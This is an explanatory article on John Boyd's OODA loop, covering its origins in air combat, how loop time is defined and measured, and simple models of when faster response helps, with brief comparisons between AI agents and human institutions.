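# OODA loops and the speed of AI systems compared with human institutions

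## What an OODA loop is and where the idea came from

An OODA loop is the cycle in which an agent observes its surroundings, orients itself by working out what the observations mean, decides what to do, and acts. The action changes the surroundings, and the cycle begins again when the agent observes the change. John Boyd (1927–1997), a colonel in the US Air Force, developed the idea in the 1970s to explain how one side in a fight can leave the other confused and reacting late. People now commonly use it to compare how fast different agents respond to events, including AI systems and the human organisations that use or oversee them.

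For example, a driver on a residential street sees a ball roll out from between two parked cars (observation). She knows that a child often runs after a ball, so she reads it as a warning (orientation). She decides to brake rather than swerve (decision) and presses the pedal (action). As the car slows, she looks at the gap again, and what she sees starts the next round.

Each of these stages takes time, and the street keeps changing meanwhile. At 50 kilometres an hour, the car covers about 14 metres every second. If the brakes begin to slow the car a second and a half after the ball appears, it has already travelled about 21 metres, and the driver's response may no longer suit the situation. This interval, from an event to the first effect of the agent's response, is the loop time. It matters more against an opponent, who runs a loop of his own and can change the situation on purpose.

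### From fighter tactics to a theory of conflict

Boyd came to the idea through air combat, as Grant Hammond recounts in his introduction to Boyd's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018), a posthumous edition of the briefing slides. Boyd joined the Air Force in 1951, flew briefly in Korea at the end of the war, and then spent six years studying and teaching tactics at the Fighter Weapons School in Nevada. He kept a 40-dollar bet that he could let any pilot start behind him and still outmanoeuvre them for a kill in under 40 seconds. By Hammond's account, he never lost it. Later, with the mathematician Tom Christie, he worked out energy–manoeuvrability theory, which compares aircraft by how readily each can gain or lose energy (in the form of speed and height) under given flying conditions.

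In the 1970s the Air Force flew two prototype fighters, the YF-16 and the YF-17, against each other. The energy diagrams predicted a close contest, but the YF-16 won by a wide margin (Brown and Osinga, 2025, *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals*). Before the flight data came in, Boyd had asked everyone with a combat simulation to name the better aircraft. In a 1989 talk transcribed by Brown, he recalled that the programs were right in some areas and wrong in others, and that their makers could not say why. His own explanation was the rate of transition, meaning how quickly an aircraft could leave one manoeuvre and enter another.

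Boyd called these sudden changes "fast transients". A pilot with an attacker close behind can slow down and turn hard, so that the attacker shoots past and becomes the target. An attacker who can do the same can stay inside the turn of a defender trying to escape.

Boyd also used fast transients to explain the Korean air war, in which American pilots shot down MiGs at a ratio that Hammond gives as 10 to 1. According to Brown and Osinga, Boyd credited good training, a cockpit with a clear view that let the pilot spot the enemy early, and the American F-86's ability to change attitude (the way it points and banks) faster than the Soviet-built MiG-15. He did not list top speed, which designers had usually prized. In the terms he adopted later, the clear view helped the pilot observe and the quick change of attitude helped him act.

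Boyd extended his ideas from aircraft to armies after he retired in 1975. While working on the design of a ground-attack aircraft, he had met German veterans of the Second World War and become interested in how their armoured forces fought. In retirement he read military history in the Pentagon library, working backwards from the 1940s to the ancient Chinese strategist Sun Tzu. He turned this research into *Patterns of Conflict*, a briefing that grew from 90 minutes to more than four hours and nearly 200 slides.

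The claim that made Boyd famous appears near the start of the presentation. He wrote that to win, a side should keep up a "faster tempo or rhythm" than its adversaries or, better still, get inside their cycle of observation, orientation, decision and action. On the slide, he listed three examples without analysing them: the F-86 against the MiG-15, the German blitzkrieg against the Maginot Line mentality in 1940, and an Israeli raid of 1976.

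### What it means to get inside an opponent's loop

In the mechanism Boyd had in mind, one side changes the situation faster than the opponent can update his picture of it. Suppose a pursuing pilot sees his target bank to the left, expects a left turn, and starts to turn left himself. If the target has meanwhile rolled to the right, the pursuer is responding to a situation that has ended. He must notice the mismatch and form a new picture, and if the target changes direction again before he has finished, the new picture will be out of date too.

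According to Boyd, a side in this position can no longer form mental images that match what it faces. Because the activity around it looks menacing and ambiguous at once, it both over-reacts and under-reacts. It might commit its reserves against a feint, for instance, or dismiss a real attack as another feint. Brown and Osinga point out that the effects of a late or mistaken response grow as the exchange goes on, so the faster side may need only an initial advantage, provided it can keep the opponent from catching up.

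Being inside an opponent's loop means changing the situation faster than the opponent can understand and respond to it. This depends on both agents, so a pilot who is inside one adversary's loop may be far too slow to get inside another's.

A side can gain the advantage by slowing its opponent as well as by speeding itself up, and Boyd wanted to do both. Better sensors and more agile aircraft speed up one's own side. Concealment and deception slow the opponent, who needs longer to interpret what he sees when he cannot trust it. Boyd also valued irregularity, because an opponent can learn a fast but steady rhythm. How much speed contributes by itself is still disputed.

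### The drawing of 1995

Boyd used the term "OODA loop" for nearly two decades without defining it on paper. For Slightly East of New's *Deconstructing The Essence of Winning and Losing*, Chet Richards, who turned Boyd's pencil draft of the loop into a computer graphic, reviewed the 319 slides that came before the draft. Only five used the term by itself, and none of them defined it. Elsewhere it almost always followed the word "inside".

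The definition finally came as a picture, in Boyd's *The Essence of Winning and Losing* (1995), a very short briefing that he revised in January 1996, a little over a year before he died. It contains the only finished diagram of the loop in his briefings, though his papers hold many prototypes. He labelled it a "sketch" and put the word "loop" in quotation marks. A printing error cut off part of the drawing in the 2018 edition of his slides, and Air University's *Errata* supplies it whole. The four stages stand in a row from left to right, and several kinds of path join them:

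| Path | Where it runs | What it would be for the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | From observation to orientation, on to decision, on to action | She sees the ball, reads it as a warning, chooses to brake and presses the pedal |
| Feedback | From decision and from action back to observation | Having chosen to brake, she checks the mirror; having braked, she feels the car slow |
| Unfolding interaction with the environment | From action, through the outside world, back to observation | A child hears the tyres and stops at the kerb, and she sees the child stop |
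| Implicit guidance and control of action | From orientation straight to action | Her foot moves before she has weighed any alternative |
| Implicit guidance and control of observation | From orientation back to observation | Her eyes go to the gap between the parked cars |

Observation also takes in outside information and "unfolding circumstances", events that the agent did not cause. Boyd wrote "hypothesis" under decision and "test" under action. On this view, a decision is a guess about what will work, and acting on it tests the guess. Brown and Osinga trace the wording to the philosopher Karl Popper, who described science as conjecture and test.

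Orientation is the stage in which an agent interprets what it observes, using its existing model of the world. It is the only one of the four stages whose contents Boyd drew in detail. He included five elements: genetic heritage, cultural traditions, previous experiences, new information, and "analyses and synthesis". Richards recalls that he and Boyd debated which arrows to draw between these elements, and that Boyd worried in particular about whether arrows should lead from new information and experience to genetic heritage. Boyd eventually connected every element to every other.

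In the fifth element, analysis means taking existing ideas apart, and synthesis means joining pieces from different sources into something new. Boyd's favourite example was the snowmobile, which combines parts of earlier inventions. He held that people cannot develop new responses to unfamiliar events without analysis and synthesis.

Implicit guidance and control is Boyd's name for action that follows directly from orientation, without a separate decision. It depends on skills that training and experience have made automatic. Richards of Slightly East of New considers these skills the real subject of the briefing, because people don't have time to train for everything and need a way to choose which skills to make automatic and to replace them when the world changes. The second implicit path, which leads back to observation, is easier to overlook. An agent's existing model of the world affects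 where it looks, and therefore which facts it receives.

Most people meet the OODA loop as a simpler diagram, a circle of four equal stages with an arrow from each to the next. According to Brown and Osinga, Boyd never drew that circle. In the circle, an agent finishes one stage before it starts the next, and it must decide before it acts. In Boyd's 1995 drawing, an agent can skip the decision, and it keeps observing while it decides and acts. The stages are also unequal in the drawing. Boyd wrote beside it that orientation shapes observation, decision and action, while feedback and other incoming information shape orientation.

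### How the idea spread

Boyd published almost nothing. He spread his ideas through briefings, which he gave more than 1,500 times to audiences that included officers, politicians and journalists. The US Marine Corps took up the ideas most fully. For five years he taught officers on the Corps's Basic Course at Quantico about manoeuvre warfare, which relies on movement, surprise and disruption more than on wearing the enemy down. Captain John Schmitt used Boyd's presentations as a primary reference when he wrote *Warfighting*, the Marine Corps manual on the subject. In the 1990s the US Joint Chiefs of Staff promised in a planning document, *Joint Vision 2010*, that American forces would achieve "OODA-loop dominance".

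Business schools and consultants adopted the loop as a model of competition, in which a company tries to read its market and change its products before its rivals have responded to the last change. Writers on cyberwarfare and computer security also used it. A defender who reads an alert, works out what it means and disconnects a machine is competing with an intruder who watches the defence and adjusts. As Brown and Osinga complain, these fields mostly took up the simple circle and the slogan of going round it faster than the other side.

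### AI agents and institutions as things with loops

An AI agent is an AI model that works toward a goal over many steps, using tools and reading the results. The model is usually a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. Because the model can only write, other software turns some of its text into actions, such as running a command or opening a web page, and returns the results to it as text.

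An AI agent asked to repair a faulty program runs it and receives an error message (observation), works out a likely cause (orientation), selects a change (decision) and edits the file (action). Then it runs the program again and repeats the process as needed. This process matches Boyd's diagram less closely at orientation. What the model learned in training shapes its interpretation somewhat as heritage and experience shape a person's, and the text gathered during the task supplies new information. But the model may produce its interpretation and its choice together, so the line between orienting and deciding is partly a matter of convention. A chatbot that answers one question has no such loop, because the person who reads the answer acts on it and observes the result. If a person must approve each of an agent's actions, the loop includes the time that person takes to respond.

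An institution is an organisation that decides by rules and roles, such as a company, a regulator, an army or a legislature. It has an OODA loop in a looser sense, because no one person has to go through all four stages. When contaminated cheese makes people ill, for example, hospitals report the cases, specialists trace them to one dairy, an official signs a recall order and shops remove the cheese from sale. An institution's orientation is partly in people's heads and partly in statutes, precedents and forms. Standing orders and trained routines are its counterpart to implicit guidance and control, since they let staff act without asking anyone.

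Boyd was comfortable with this extension. He treated platoons, headquarters, businesses and whole societies as living systems that observe, learn and adapt. J. P. Storr, a major writing in the *RUSI Journal* in 2001, objected that real military command contains no OODA loops, because many decision processes run at once at different levels. Brown and Osinga answer that Boyd had allowed for this. In *Patterns of Conflict*, each unit has its own cycle, cycles are longer at higher levels of the organisation, and the faster cycles below should fit within the slower, larger pattern above. With nested loops like these, a food inspector with standing powers can seal a faulty freezer on the spot while her agency is still deliberating over a recall and the legislature has yet to take up the law on dairies.

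## How the length of a loop is defined and measured

A food inspector who seals a faulty freezer within the hour has a shorter loop than a legislature that takes two years to change the law on dairies. To work out how much shorter, someone has to choose the event that starts the clock and the event that stops it. Loop time, from the event to the first effect of the response, is the sum of four stage times:

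loop time = observation time + orientation time + decision time + action time

Observation time lasts from the event until the agent receives some sign of it. Orientation time then lasts until the agent has worked out what the sign means, decision time until it commits to a response, and action time until that response first changes something outside the agent. Waiting counts toward the stage in which it happens, so a report that spends the weekend in the post adds two days to observation time. *Analysis of OODA Loop based on Adversarial for Complex Game Environments* (2022), which models combat mathematically, also gives each of the four stages its own duration.

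Each stage begins when the one before it ends, so the loop's total length depends only on when the first stage begins and when the last one ends. Two people can disagree about when the driver stopped interpreting the ball and started choosing to brake, and still agree that the car began to slow after a second and a half. If her foot moved before she had weighed any alternative (Boyd's implicit guidance and control), the decision time is zero and the total is still a second and a half.

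### Where the clock starts and stops

A recall of contaminated cheese shows how much the length of a loop depends on which events are chosen as its start and end. Suppose the cheese reaches the shops on day 0 and the first customer falls ill on day 4. A hospital's report reaches the food agency on day 9, and specialists trace the illness to one dairy on day 20. An official signs the recall on day 22. The first shops clear their shelves on day 23 and the last on day 30.

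| Clock starts when | Clock stops when | Days |
|---|---|---|
| The cheese reaches the shops | The first shops clear their shelves | 23 |
| The first customer falls ill | The first shops clear their shelves | 19 |
| The hospital's report reaches the agency | The official signs the recall | 13 |
| Specialists trace the dairy | The official signs the recall | 2 |
| The cheese reaches the shops | The last shops clear their shelves | 30 |

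The 23 and 19 days are both loop times, but for different events, so anyone who reports a loop time has to name the event. The 23 days consist of 9 for observation, 11 for orientation, 2 for decision and 1 for action. An agency that wanted to look quick could truthfully report 2 days, but that covers only the decision, and customers are no safer until the agency acts on it. The 30 days measure how long the agency takes to complete its response, which matters a great deal to people still eating the cheese but is different from the time to the first effect.

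### Storr's objection

Jim Storr, a British officer, denied that military command contains OODA loops. A division (a formation of 10,000 soldiers or more) takes at least 12 hours to plan an operation and about 24 to carry it out, so he argued that one loop should last at least 36 hours. Yet divisions in the Gulf War and other recent operations reacted far faster. Richards (2020), in *Boyd's OODA Loop*, an article for the Norwegian naval journal *Necesse*, quotes the argument from Osinga's *Science, Strategy and War* (2005). In Storr's account, armed forces observe, orient and act continuously and make decisions occasionally, rather than waiting until they have acted to observe again.

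His numbers do refute a strict sequence of stages. A division would need 36 hours to react only if it had to finish each operation before it could notice anything new. In a hypothetical case, a division is five hours into an attack when enemy tanks appear on its flank. A patrol reports them within 20 minutes. The commander takes 10 minutes to understand the report and order a reserve battalion to block the road, and the battalion's leading company opens fire 90 minutes later. The loop time for this event is two hours, during which the rest of the division continues the original attack.

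Storr's 36 hours also run to the end of an operation, whereas loop time stops at the first effect. Even when a division plans something entirely new, the enemy may feel the first effect soon after the 12 hours of planning, when the leading troops move. The time from an event to the first effect of the response can be measured whatever else the division is doing, so the objection doesn't rule out this measure. Storr went further and called the whole idea of getting inside an enemy's decision cycle deeply flawed. The arithmetic doesn't support that conclusion, because one side can change the situation first even if neither side works in a cycle.

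Boyd never drew the loop as a strict sequence, but Richards grants that Boyd informally described it much that way in his briefings. Storr was therefore criticizing a version that officers had heard.

An agent can also run through the loop continuously, and an observer can still time its rhythm. *Unifying warfighting functions in mathematical modelling* (2023) represents the state of each decision-maker as a point moving round a circle, with links that let decision-makers affect one another's progress. An unlinked point that moves at a steady ω radians an hour takes 2π/ω hours to go round once. The time between a particular event and the agent's response can differ from this period, because the event may arrive just before the agent looks or just after.

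In *The Human Face of War*, Storr also argued that the biographies of fighter aces contain almost no sign of repeated cycles, only quick, decisive action based on a largely intuitive grasp of the situation. Beakley replies in *Boyd, Aerial Combat and the OODA Loop* that observation and action can happen almost simultaneously and the stages between them still occur. A trained pilot has done most of his orienting before he takes off, and seeing the enemy aircraft gives him the one piece of information he still needs.

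Beakley contrasts this with a slower fight, in which a MiG-21 attacks an American A-7 from below. The A-7 pilot is protecting a group of bombers from missile sites. Escaping would leave the group more exposed, and he would rather run towards the sea, where rescuers might reach him if he has to eject. He has to think about when and where to turn, and an observer could tell the stages of his loop apart.

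An analyst can therefore often time the whole loop of a fast, practised response but cannot reliably divide that time between orientation and decision. Beakley's answer also implies that much of the orienting happens before the event, so the loop time does not include it. The same is true of an AI model. Its training may take months, but its loop for a given event begins only when the event occurs.

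### Waiting to decide

Much of an institution's loop can be waiting. Suppose a company's board meets every 30 days. After an event, the staff need 5 days to prepare a briefing, the board decides at its next meeting, and the company needs 3 more days to act. If events come at random times, the wait between the briefing and the meeting ranges from 0 to 30 days and averages 15.

- Shortest loop time: 5 + 0 + 3 = 8 days
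- Mean loop time: 5 + 15 + 3 = 23 days
- Longest loop time: 5 + 30 + 3 = 38 days

Software that wrote the briefing instantly would cut the mean to 18 days and the longest case to 33. If the board kept the slow briefings but met every 10 days, the mean would fall to 13 days and the longest case to 18. Halving the time the directors spend discussing each item would save only minutes in a loop that lasts weeks.

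The 30 days between meetings are the board's decision interval, the time between one decision and the next. A decision interval can be longer or shorter than the loop time. In an old shower, hot water may take 12 seconds to travel from the boiler. A person who adjusts the tap every 3 seconds has a decision interval of 3 seconds and a loop time of at least 12. She makes about four adjustments before she feels the result of the first, so she may well scald herself.

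### Delays that the simple loop leaves out

Berndt Brehmer, a Swedish psychologist who studied command, revised Boyd's loop to account for such lags and called his version the dynamic OODA loop, or DOODA loop. *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial–Intelligence–Enabled Command and Control* (Simpson, El Sawah and colleagues, 2021) summarises the case for it: the plain OODA loop omits several functions of command, including planning and the criteria for ending a task, and it overemphasises speed because it omits delays in the system.

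*Ciberseguridad Inteligente* (2015), a Spanish-language work on computer security, lists four delays from Brehmer's model. A forest fire can illustrate them, with invented times:

| Delay | What it covers | In the forest fire | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information delay | From a change in the world until the decision-maker learns of it | A lookout notices the smoke and telephones | 10 |
| Decision time | From the news until the order | The fire chief picks a crew | 2 |
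| Dead time | From the order until the action begins | The crew load the engine and drive to the fire | 25 |
| Time constant | From the start of the action until it has had most of its effect | Water brings the flames down | 20 |

The crew takes 37 minutes to get water on the fire, and 2 of those minutes are the fire chief deciding what to do. If he decided twice as fast, the fire would burn for one minute less, while a second fire station might save 15 minutes.

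The sum of the four stages can include these delays, because the information delay is part of observation and the dead time is part of action. People leave them out when they time only the decision. *Ciberseguridad Inteligente* attributes this omission to the OODA model itself, which it says considers only the time spent on decisions. That criticism applies more to the popular circular diagram than to Boyd's sketch, which has a path from action through the outside world and back to observation. But Boyd gave no durations for his paths, so the sketch cannot be used to calculate a delay.

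The time constant mostly falls after the first effect, so it adds little to the loop time, but it still affects what the agent should do next. A fire chief who looks at the flames five minutes after the first water lands may think the crew has failed and send a second crew, even though the first would have put the fire out on its own.

### Why a much faster decision may shorten the loop only a little

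In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out a limit on the benefit of running a program on many processors. The processors can speed up only the part of the work that they can share, and the rest takes as long as before. The same reasoning, known as Amdahl's law, applies to a loop. If a share *p* of the loop time becomes *s* times faster and the remainder doesn't change, the whole loop becomes faster by a factor of

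1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If orienting and deciding take up 60% of a loop's time and a machine does them 100 times faster, they shrink to 0.6% of the original time. Observing and acting still take 40%, so the new loop lasts 40.6% as long as the old one and is about 2.46 times faster. An infinitely fast machine would raise that only to 2.5 times, because the 40% would remain. To make the whole loop 10 times faster, the agent would also have to observe and act more than 4 times faster.

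The cheese recall gives a similar result. Orientation and decision took 13 of its 23 days. If they were 100 times faster, they would take about three hours, but the 9 days before the hospital's report arrived and the day before the shops acted would remain. The whole recall would be about 2.3 times faster.

The overall gain depends heavily on how much of the loop the machine takes over. If it takes over the steps that fill 90% of the loop's time, the same hundredfold gain makes the whole loop about 9 times faster. At 99%, the loop becomes about 50 times faster. A loop that runs almost entirely inside computers can therefore gain far more from a faster machine than one that includes a hospital, a lorry or a monthly meeting.

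The law assumes that the remaining stages stay the same, but in practice they may not. A food agency that could interpret reports in seconds might start to collect thousands of weak signals, such as pharmacy sales, and notice the outbreak days earlier. A faster stage can also save no time. If the staff would have finished a briefing a week before the meeting anyway, finishing it sooner doesn't bring the decision forward.

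### Throughput, tempo and time horizon

Throughput is the number of responses that an agent or organisation completes in a given time. If one copy of an AI agent takes 10 minutes to repair a failed web server, it repairs six an hour. A thousand copies working in parallel repair 6,000 an hour. This raises throughput a thousandfold, but each loop still takes 10 minutes, so the customers of any one server wait just as long.

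Loop time can't be calculated from throughput alone. On average, the number of loops in progress equals the throughput multiplied by the loop time (Little's law). The thousand copies, taking 10 minutes per repair, complete 6,000 repairs an hour. 60,000 technicians who each took 10 hours per repair would also complete 6,000 an hour.

Extra copies do help when there is a queue. If a thousand servers fail at once and each repair takes 10 minutes, one copy needs almost seven days to fix them all. A thousand copies can finish in 10 minutes, but a million copies would be no faster. To go below 10 minutes, several copies would have to split a single repair, and Amdahl's law limits how much time that saves.

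Dividing work among more people also adds to the communication they must handle. In a chapter of *The Big Issue* (2003), a collection of British Army essays republished by the US Defense Department's Command and Control Research Program (CCRP), Storr observes that the information passing among a group grows roughly with the square of its size, while the group's capacity to deal with it grows only in proportion to its size. Ten people form 45 pairs and 20 people form 190, so a headquarters that doubles its staff may have about four times as much to communicate. Storr calls this explanation somewhat simplistic and grants that information technology helps.

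Tempo is the pace and rhythm of an agent's actions as its opponent experiences them. An artillery battery that fires every five minutes has a high tempo, even if its officers chose the targets the day before and would need an hour to respond to a new one. An average rate of fire doesn't capture rhythm. Two batteries may each fire 12 salvos an hour, but if one fires at regular intervals and the other in two sudden bursts, the people under fire can learn when to take cover only from the regular one.

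Richards notes that an agent bound to the simple circle could produce the irregularity Boyd valued only by alternating between fast and slow loops, whereas an agent that acts straight from orientation can strike whenever it senses an opening. The Government of Canada's *The OODA Loop and the Half-Beat* (2023) similarly argues that timing matters as much as speed in interrupting an opponent's loop.

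An AI model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the model completes at a stated success rate. Researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks, give the model the same tasks, and estimate the task length at which it succeeds, say, half the time. A model with a 50% time horizon of four hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours. The time horizon doesn't measure the model's speed, though the two are easy to confuse because both are given in minutes or hours. The model might need 10 minutes or a whole day for a task that takes a person four hours.

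The time horizon affects loop time indirectly, because a failed attempt produces no useful response. Suppose the model needs 10 minutes for each attempt and a person needs 20 minutes to check it. If half of the attempts succeed, and each is independent of the last, the model needs two attempts on average. A good result then takes an average of 60 minutes, including 40 minutes of checking. If the model fails because it lacks some knowledge, the attempts are not independent, and it may keep failing however many times it tries.

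### Nested loops

*Analysis of OODA Loop based on Adversarial for Complex Game Environments* identifies the fire-control loop of a close-range weapon as the smallest of the nested loops in a tactical combat system. An institution with nested loops has no single loop time, because the time depends on which level handles the event.

Suppose the food inspector deals with each case in one hour but has to refer one in 20 to headquarters, which takes 10 more days. Her median loop time is one hour, but the mean is 13 hours because of the rare referrals, and one food business in 20 waits more than 10 days.

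An organisation can shorten many of its loops by letting the inner levels act alone. In CCRP's collection, Storr defends mission command, the British doctrine under which a commander states what he intends and leaves subordinates to choose how to achieve it. He argues that this latitude makes orders quicker to write, send and understand. He adds that armies that have to refer every tactical decision to their national capitals cannot match the tempo of those that don't. His account helps explain how the divisions he cites in his objection reacted in much less than 36 hours.

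The outer loops also use up time that the inner ones need. According to a note elsewhere in the collection, the norm in British national operations is for a headquarters to keep a third of the available planning time and leave the rest to the headquarters below it. A division with 12 hours until an attack would keep 4 and pass on 8. If each lower level followed the same rule, a brigade would keep 2 hours 40 minutes and a battalion about 1 hour 47 minutes, leaving its companies about three and a half hours. If the division took 6 hours instead of 4, the companies would have 2 hours 40 minutes, almost an hour less.

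### What makes a speed ratio fair

The speed ratio is the slower agent's loop time divided by the faster agent's, for the same kind of event and the same standard of response. Comparing different events or standards can easily produce an enormous ratio. If a bank's software flags a suspicious payment in 2 seconds and its fraud department takes 2 days to refund a victim, the ratio is 86,400. But the software has only raised an alarm, while the department has listened to the customer, checked the account and paid the refund.

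For a fair comparison, both loops might start when a thief uses a stolen card and end when the bank blocks it, with both held to the bank's limit on mistaken blocks. Suppose a clerk always takes 20 minutes and the software takes 2 seconds, a ratio of 600. Now suppose the software cannot meet the limit in a tenth of cases and passes them to the clerk. The median ratio is still 600, but the software's mean time rises to 122 seconds, so the ratio of the means is about 10. In the slowest tenth of cases, the software saves no time. A comparison should therefore report both the median and the slow cases, because the median alone would mislead anyone worried about the hard cases.

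A measure of response time should also account for whether the decision lasts. Richards cites a 1995 paper on car development, which found that a company can shorten total design time by making decisions that nobody has to revisit, rather than by deciding sooner than its competitors. If a quick answer fails and someone has to redo it, the measured time should run until there is an answer that holds.

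Some events never get a response. Beakley reports that most pilots shot down in the air war over Vietnam had not seen their attacker. A pilot who never reacted has no loop time to record. Averaging only the pilots who reacted would leave out the worst cases and make the group look faster than it was. An analyst could avoid this by reporting the share of events that went unanswered alongside the median response time for the rest.

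An opponent's loop is harder to time than a colleague's. *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, from JAPCC, a NATO-affiliated centre for air power, warns that talk of outpacing an adversary's loop may wrongly imply that the adversary has the same information as one's own side and reasons the same way. An enemy headquarters that does nothing for two days may be slow, or it may have understood the situation within an hour and chosen to wait. An outside observer could tell which only from records of what the headquarters knew and when it decided.

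## What a shorter loop gains and when speed does not help

An agent responds to the world as it was when its loop began, so, other things being equal, the side with the shorter loop acts on fresher information. In a contest, it also changes the situation before the slower side's response arrives, which makes that response out of date. According to *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption*, people in military circles hope this forces the opponent to observe, orient and decide all over again, and so to give up the initiative.

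The gain from a shorter loop isn't proportional to the time saved. Suppose a gun crew drives away 10 minutes after opening fire, and the enemy needs 25 minutes from the first shot to land a shell on the spot. The shell hits an empty field. Cutting the enemy's loop to 12 minutes doesn't change that, but cutting it to 9 minutes lets the enemy hit the gun. The crew also gains nothing by leaving after 5 minutes if the enemy still needs 25.

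The condition "other things being equal" rarely holds, because an agent usually gives up some accuracy, preparation or agreement to act faster. Three simple models, none of which requires an opponent, show how much an agent can gain from speed and what it can lose.

### Harm that grows during the delay

If harm doubles every *d* days, a delay of *L* days multiplies it by 2^(*L*/*d*). With a doubling time of 5 days, a delay of 20 days multiplies the harm by 16 and a delay of 10 days by 4, so halving the delay in this case cuts the final harm to a quarter.

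Suppose malicious software has infected 10 of a company's 1,000 computers. One security team can stop it after 10 days and another after 20. How much the faster team saves depends on how quickly the infection spreads:

| Infections double every | Infected after 10 days | Infected after 20 days |
|---|---|---|
| 50 days | about 11 | about 13 |
| 5 days | 40 | 160 |
| 1 day | all 1,000 | all 1,000 |

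With the slow infection, the faster team saves about two computers. With the fastest one, the company loses its whole network within a week, and both teams arrive too late. A team that took 3 days would have found 80 infected computers. A given cut in loop time can therefore be worth a great deal or nothing, depending on the pace of events. (Real infections slow down as they run out of computers to infect, so simple doubling overstates the later figures.)

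### Correction that arrives late

A warehouse manager wants to hold her stock at a fixed level. Each day she orders extra boxes equal to a fraction *k* of the shortage she sees, and they arrive *L* days later. When she has a surplus, she cuts her usual order by the same rule. If *x*(*t*) is the shortage on day *t*, it changes at the rate

d*x*/d*t* = −*k* · *x*(*t* − *L*)

Today's deliveries depend on the shortage *L* days ago. The shortage dies away only if *k* × *L* is below π/2 (about 1.57). At that limit, the stock swings between shortage and surplus forever, and each full cycle lasts four times as long as the delay. The largest deliveries, which the manager ordered when the shortage was at its worst, arrive when the stock is back to normal and push it into surplus. Above the limit, each swing is larger than the last.

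With a 10-day delay, *k* must stay below about 0.157, so she can safely correct at most about 16% of the shortage per day. Suppose a leak ruins 100 boxes on day 0.

- At 20% a day, she closes the gap by day 15, but boxes she has already ordered keep coming. The surplus reaches 150 on day 25, and the next shortage is worse still.
- At 10% a day, the surplus peaks at 50 on day 30, and the later swings get smaller.
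- At 3% a day, she never has a surplus, but about half of the shortage remains after four weeks.

A system that is slow to correct errors must make small corrections, or it will over-correct. If deliveries took 5 days, she could correct 20% a day and the swings would die away. A regulator that learned the effect of each rule only two years later would face the same trade-off between firm and stable corrections.

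The manager can also fix the problem without speeding up, by counting the boxes already on order. She will then order 100 and stop. A better model of the situation (in Boyd's terms, better orientation) can partly replace a shorter loop, as long as she knows how long deliveries take.

### Quick attempts and careful ones

An agent can often choose between many quick attempts and a few careful ones. If one-hour attempts succeed 5% of the time and ten-hour attempts succeed 80% of the time, success takes an average of 20 hours with the quick attempts and 12.5 hours with the careful ones. Both averages assume that attempts are independent and that failures do no harm.

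| | One-hour attempts, 5% succeed | Ten-hour attempts, 80% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time to success | 20 hours | 12.5 hours |
| Chance of success within 5 hours | 23% | 0% |
| Chance of success within 10 hours | 40% | 80% |
| Mean number of failures first | 19 | 0.25 |
| Mean time if each failure takes 2 hours to undo | 58 hours | 13 hours |
| Chance of ever succeeding if each failure has a 10% chance of ending the task | 34% | 98% |

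Only the quick method could meet a five-hour deadline. It would also be faster on average if its success rate rose above 8%. At 10%, for example, it would take 10 hours on average, compared with 12.5 for the careful method.

The quick method easily loses that lead when failures do damage. At a 10% success rate it fails nine times on average before it succeeds, so the careful method becomes faster if each failure takes more than about 17 minutes to undo. Where a single failure can end the task, as when a bomb technician cuts the wrong wire, the average time matters much less than the chance of finishing.

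### Models in which both sides have a loop

In a contest, the pace of events depends partly on the opponent. *Fixed points and stability in the two-network frustrated Kuramoto model* (Kalloniatis and Zuparic, 2015) studies two competing teams, Blue and Red. Each member moves round a circle that represents the decision cycle. The paper adapts the Kuramoto model, which describes how coupled rhythms, such as the clapping of an audience, synchronise. Each member tries to keep in step with its teammates, and those in contact with the other team also try to stay a chosen distance ahead of it in the cycle.

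If the two teams are the same size and react to each other equally strongly, Blue's average lead α changes at roughly this rate:

dα/d*t* ≈ (ω_B − ω_R) + *g* · sin(φ − α) − *g* · sin(ψ + α)

Here ω_B and ω_R are the average speeds at which Blue and Red would go round the loop if left alone, and *g* is how strongly they react to each other. Blue wants a lead of φ and Red a lead of ψ, with a full cycle equal to 2π. If the two sides hardly react to each other, the difference between ω_B and ω_R determines who gets ahead. When *g* is large enough, the gap between them settles to a constant size.

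In the main example, each team has 21 members, 16 of whom face an opponent. Blue is a strict hierarchy and Red is a random network. Red is naturally about 10% faster (0.551 against 0.503) and would keep lapping Blue if they didn't interact. Red aims only to keep level (ψ = 0). Blue does best by aiming to be about 0.41 of a cycle ahead, and it actually holds a lead of about a sixth of a cycle. At that lead, with *g* at about 0.305, the reactions push Blue forward by 0.305 × (1.00 − 0.84), or about 0.05, which offsets Red's natural advantage of 0.048.

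Blue can't get further ahead by aiming for a bigger lead. Its effort to advance is strongest when its lead is a quarter of a cycle short of its aim, and weakens as the shortfall grows. Once Blue aims to be about 0.475 of a cycle ahead, it can no longer hold a steady lead and slips behind Red.

In Kalloniatis and Zuparic's model, a naturally slower side can stay ahead if it reacts strongly enough to its opponent. Blue has an easier task here because Red doesn't seek a lead of its own. The model is also based on the assumption that a side gains nothing by lapping its opponent.

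*Unifying warfighting functions in mathematical modelling* adds combat. Each side inflicts losses in proportion to its numbers, its weapons and an organisational factor:

organisational factor = cohesion × (1 + sin Δ) / 2

Cohesion runs from 0, when a side's members are spread around the cycle, to 1, when they are all in step. Δ is the side's lead. If both sides are fully cohesive and neither leads, each has a factor of 0.5. If one leads by a quarter of a cycle, its factor is 1 and its opponent's is 0. At half a cycle, both factors are back to 0.5. The benefit of a lead and the point at which more lead stops helping are therefore both assumptions of the model.

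In the simulated battles based on those assumptions, both sides start with 2,100 fighters and equally effective weapons. When both aim for a quarter-cycle lead, neither can hold it, and they keep overtaking each other. Red still wins because it gets ahead first and inflicts early losses that leave Blue with fewer fighters to strike back.

Results change when losses affect decision-making. In one run, each side becomes less able to stay ahead as it loses fighters. Blue leads for most of the battle, but Red stays more cohesive, overtakes it and destroys it. In another, each side tries harder to stay ahead as its losses mount. Red concentrates so much on Blue that its own members lose coordination with each other, and its effectiveness collapses. A faster pace can therefore harm a side more than the lead helps it if the pace breaks up the team.

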